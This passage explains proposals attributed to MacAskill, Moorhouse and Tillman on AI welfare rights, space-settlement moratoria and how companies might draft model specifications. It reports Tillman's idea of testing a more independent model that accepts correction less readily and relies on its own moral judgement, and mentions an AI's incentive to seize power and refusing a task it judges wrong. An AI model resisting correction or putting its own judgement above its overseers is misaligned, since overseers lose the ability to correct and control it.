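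MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest some more limited protections. The law could require that any sentient AI be able to express its interests accurately and to refuse a task for good reasons. If a digital mind had asked to leave a situation permanently, its owner might have to stop reloading it from a saved copy. They don't think such rules should depend on agreement about which systems are conscious, since agreement is unlikely. Economic rights, such as owning property and making contracts, need more study because they could reduce an AI's incentive to seize power but could also give it more power.

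Decisions about how to allocate space may not be able to wait, even though few people expect interstellar probes soon. MacAskill thinks there may be only a few years between leaders realising that large-scale settlement is close and the settlement itself, and a fast takeoff could shorten that period further. By default, whoever gets there first would keep what they took. Voluntary restraint is also fragile when many groups can act. If ten countries and companies each had an independent 10% chance of breaking a moratorium within a decade, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one did.

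This makes space the clearest case for a firm early agreement to postpone a decision. MacAskill suggests adding a clause to a new space treaty or law that would require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the Solar System or claims resources there. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because hardly anyone has plans it would affect. Other rules could come into force only when the space economy reached 1% of the Earth's. He thinks the world probably won't delay widespread use of space resources, so public proposals for dividing them fairly would also help.

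A company can't postpone the wording of its model specification, because it has to train each new model to behave in some way, but it can make the wording easier to change. In his Forethought essay, Tillman recommends that companies prepare alternative specifications, with matching training data and tests, and try them on models that only their own staff use. One such specification could describe the more independent kind of model that he thinks the best future may require, which would accept correction less readily and rely more on its own moral judgement. A company that had tested this alternative could switch to it quickly, or might discover before switching that it was a bad idea.

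He also wants companies to look for "wet cement" moments, when AI is about to be used in a new way and nobody has yet set a standard. For example, few settled rules cover how honest an AI agent must be with people other than its user, such as someone it is bargaining with. Other cases need an answer before they occur. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks what an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President should do if the President gives an order that might be unconstitutional. The specification would have to say how sure the AI must be before it refuses.
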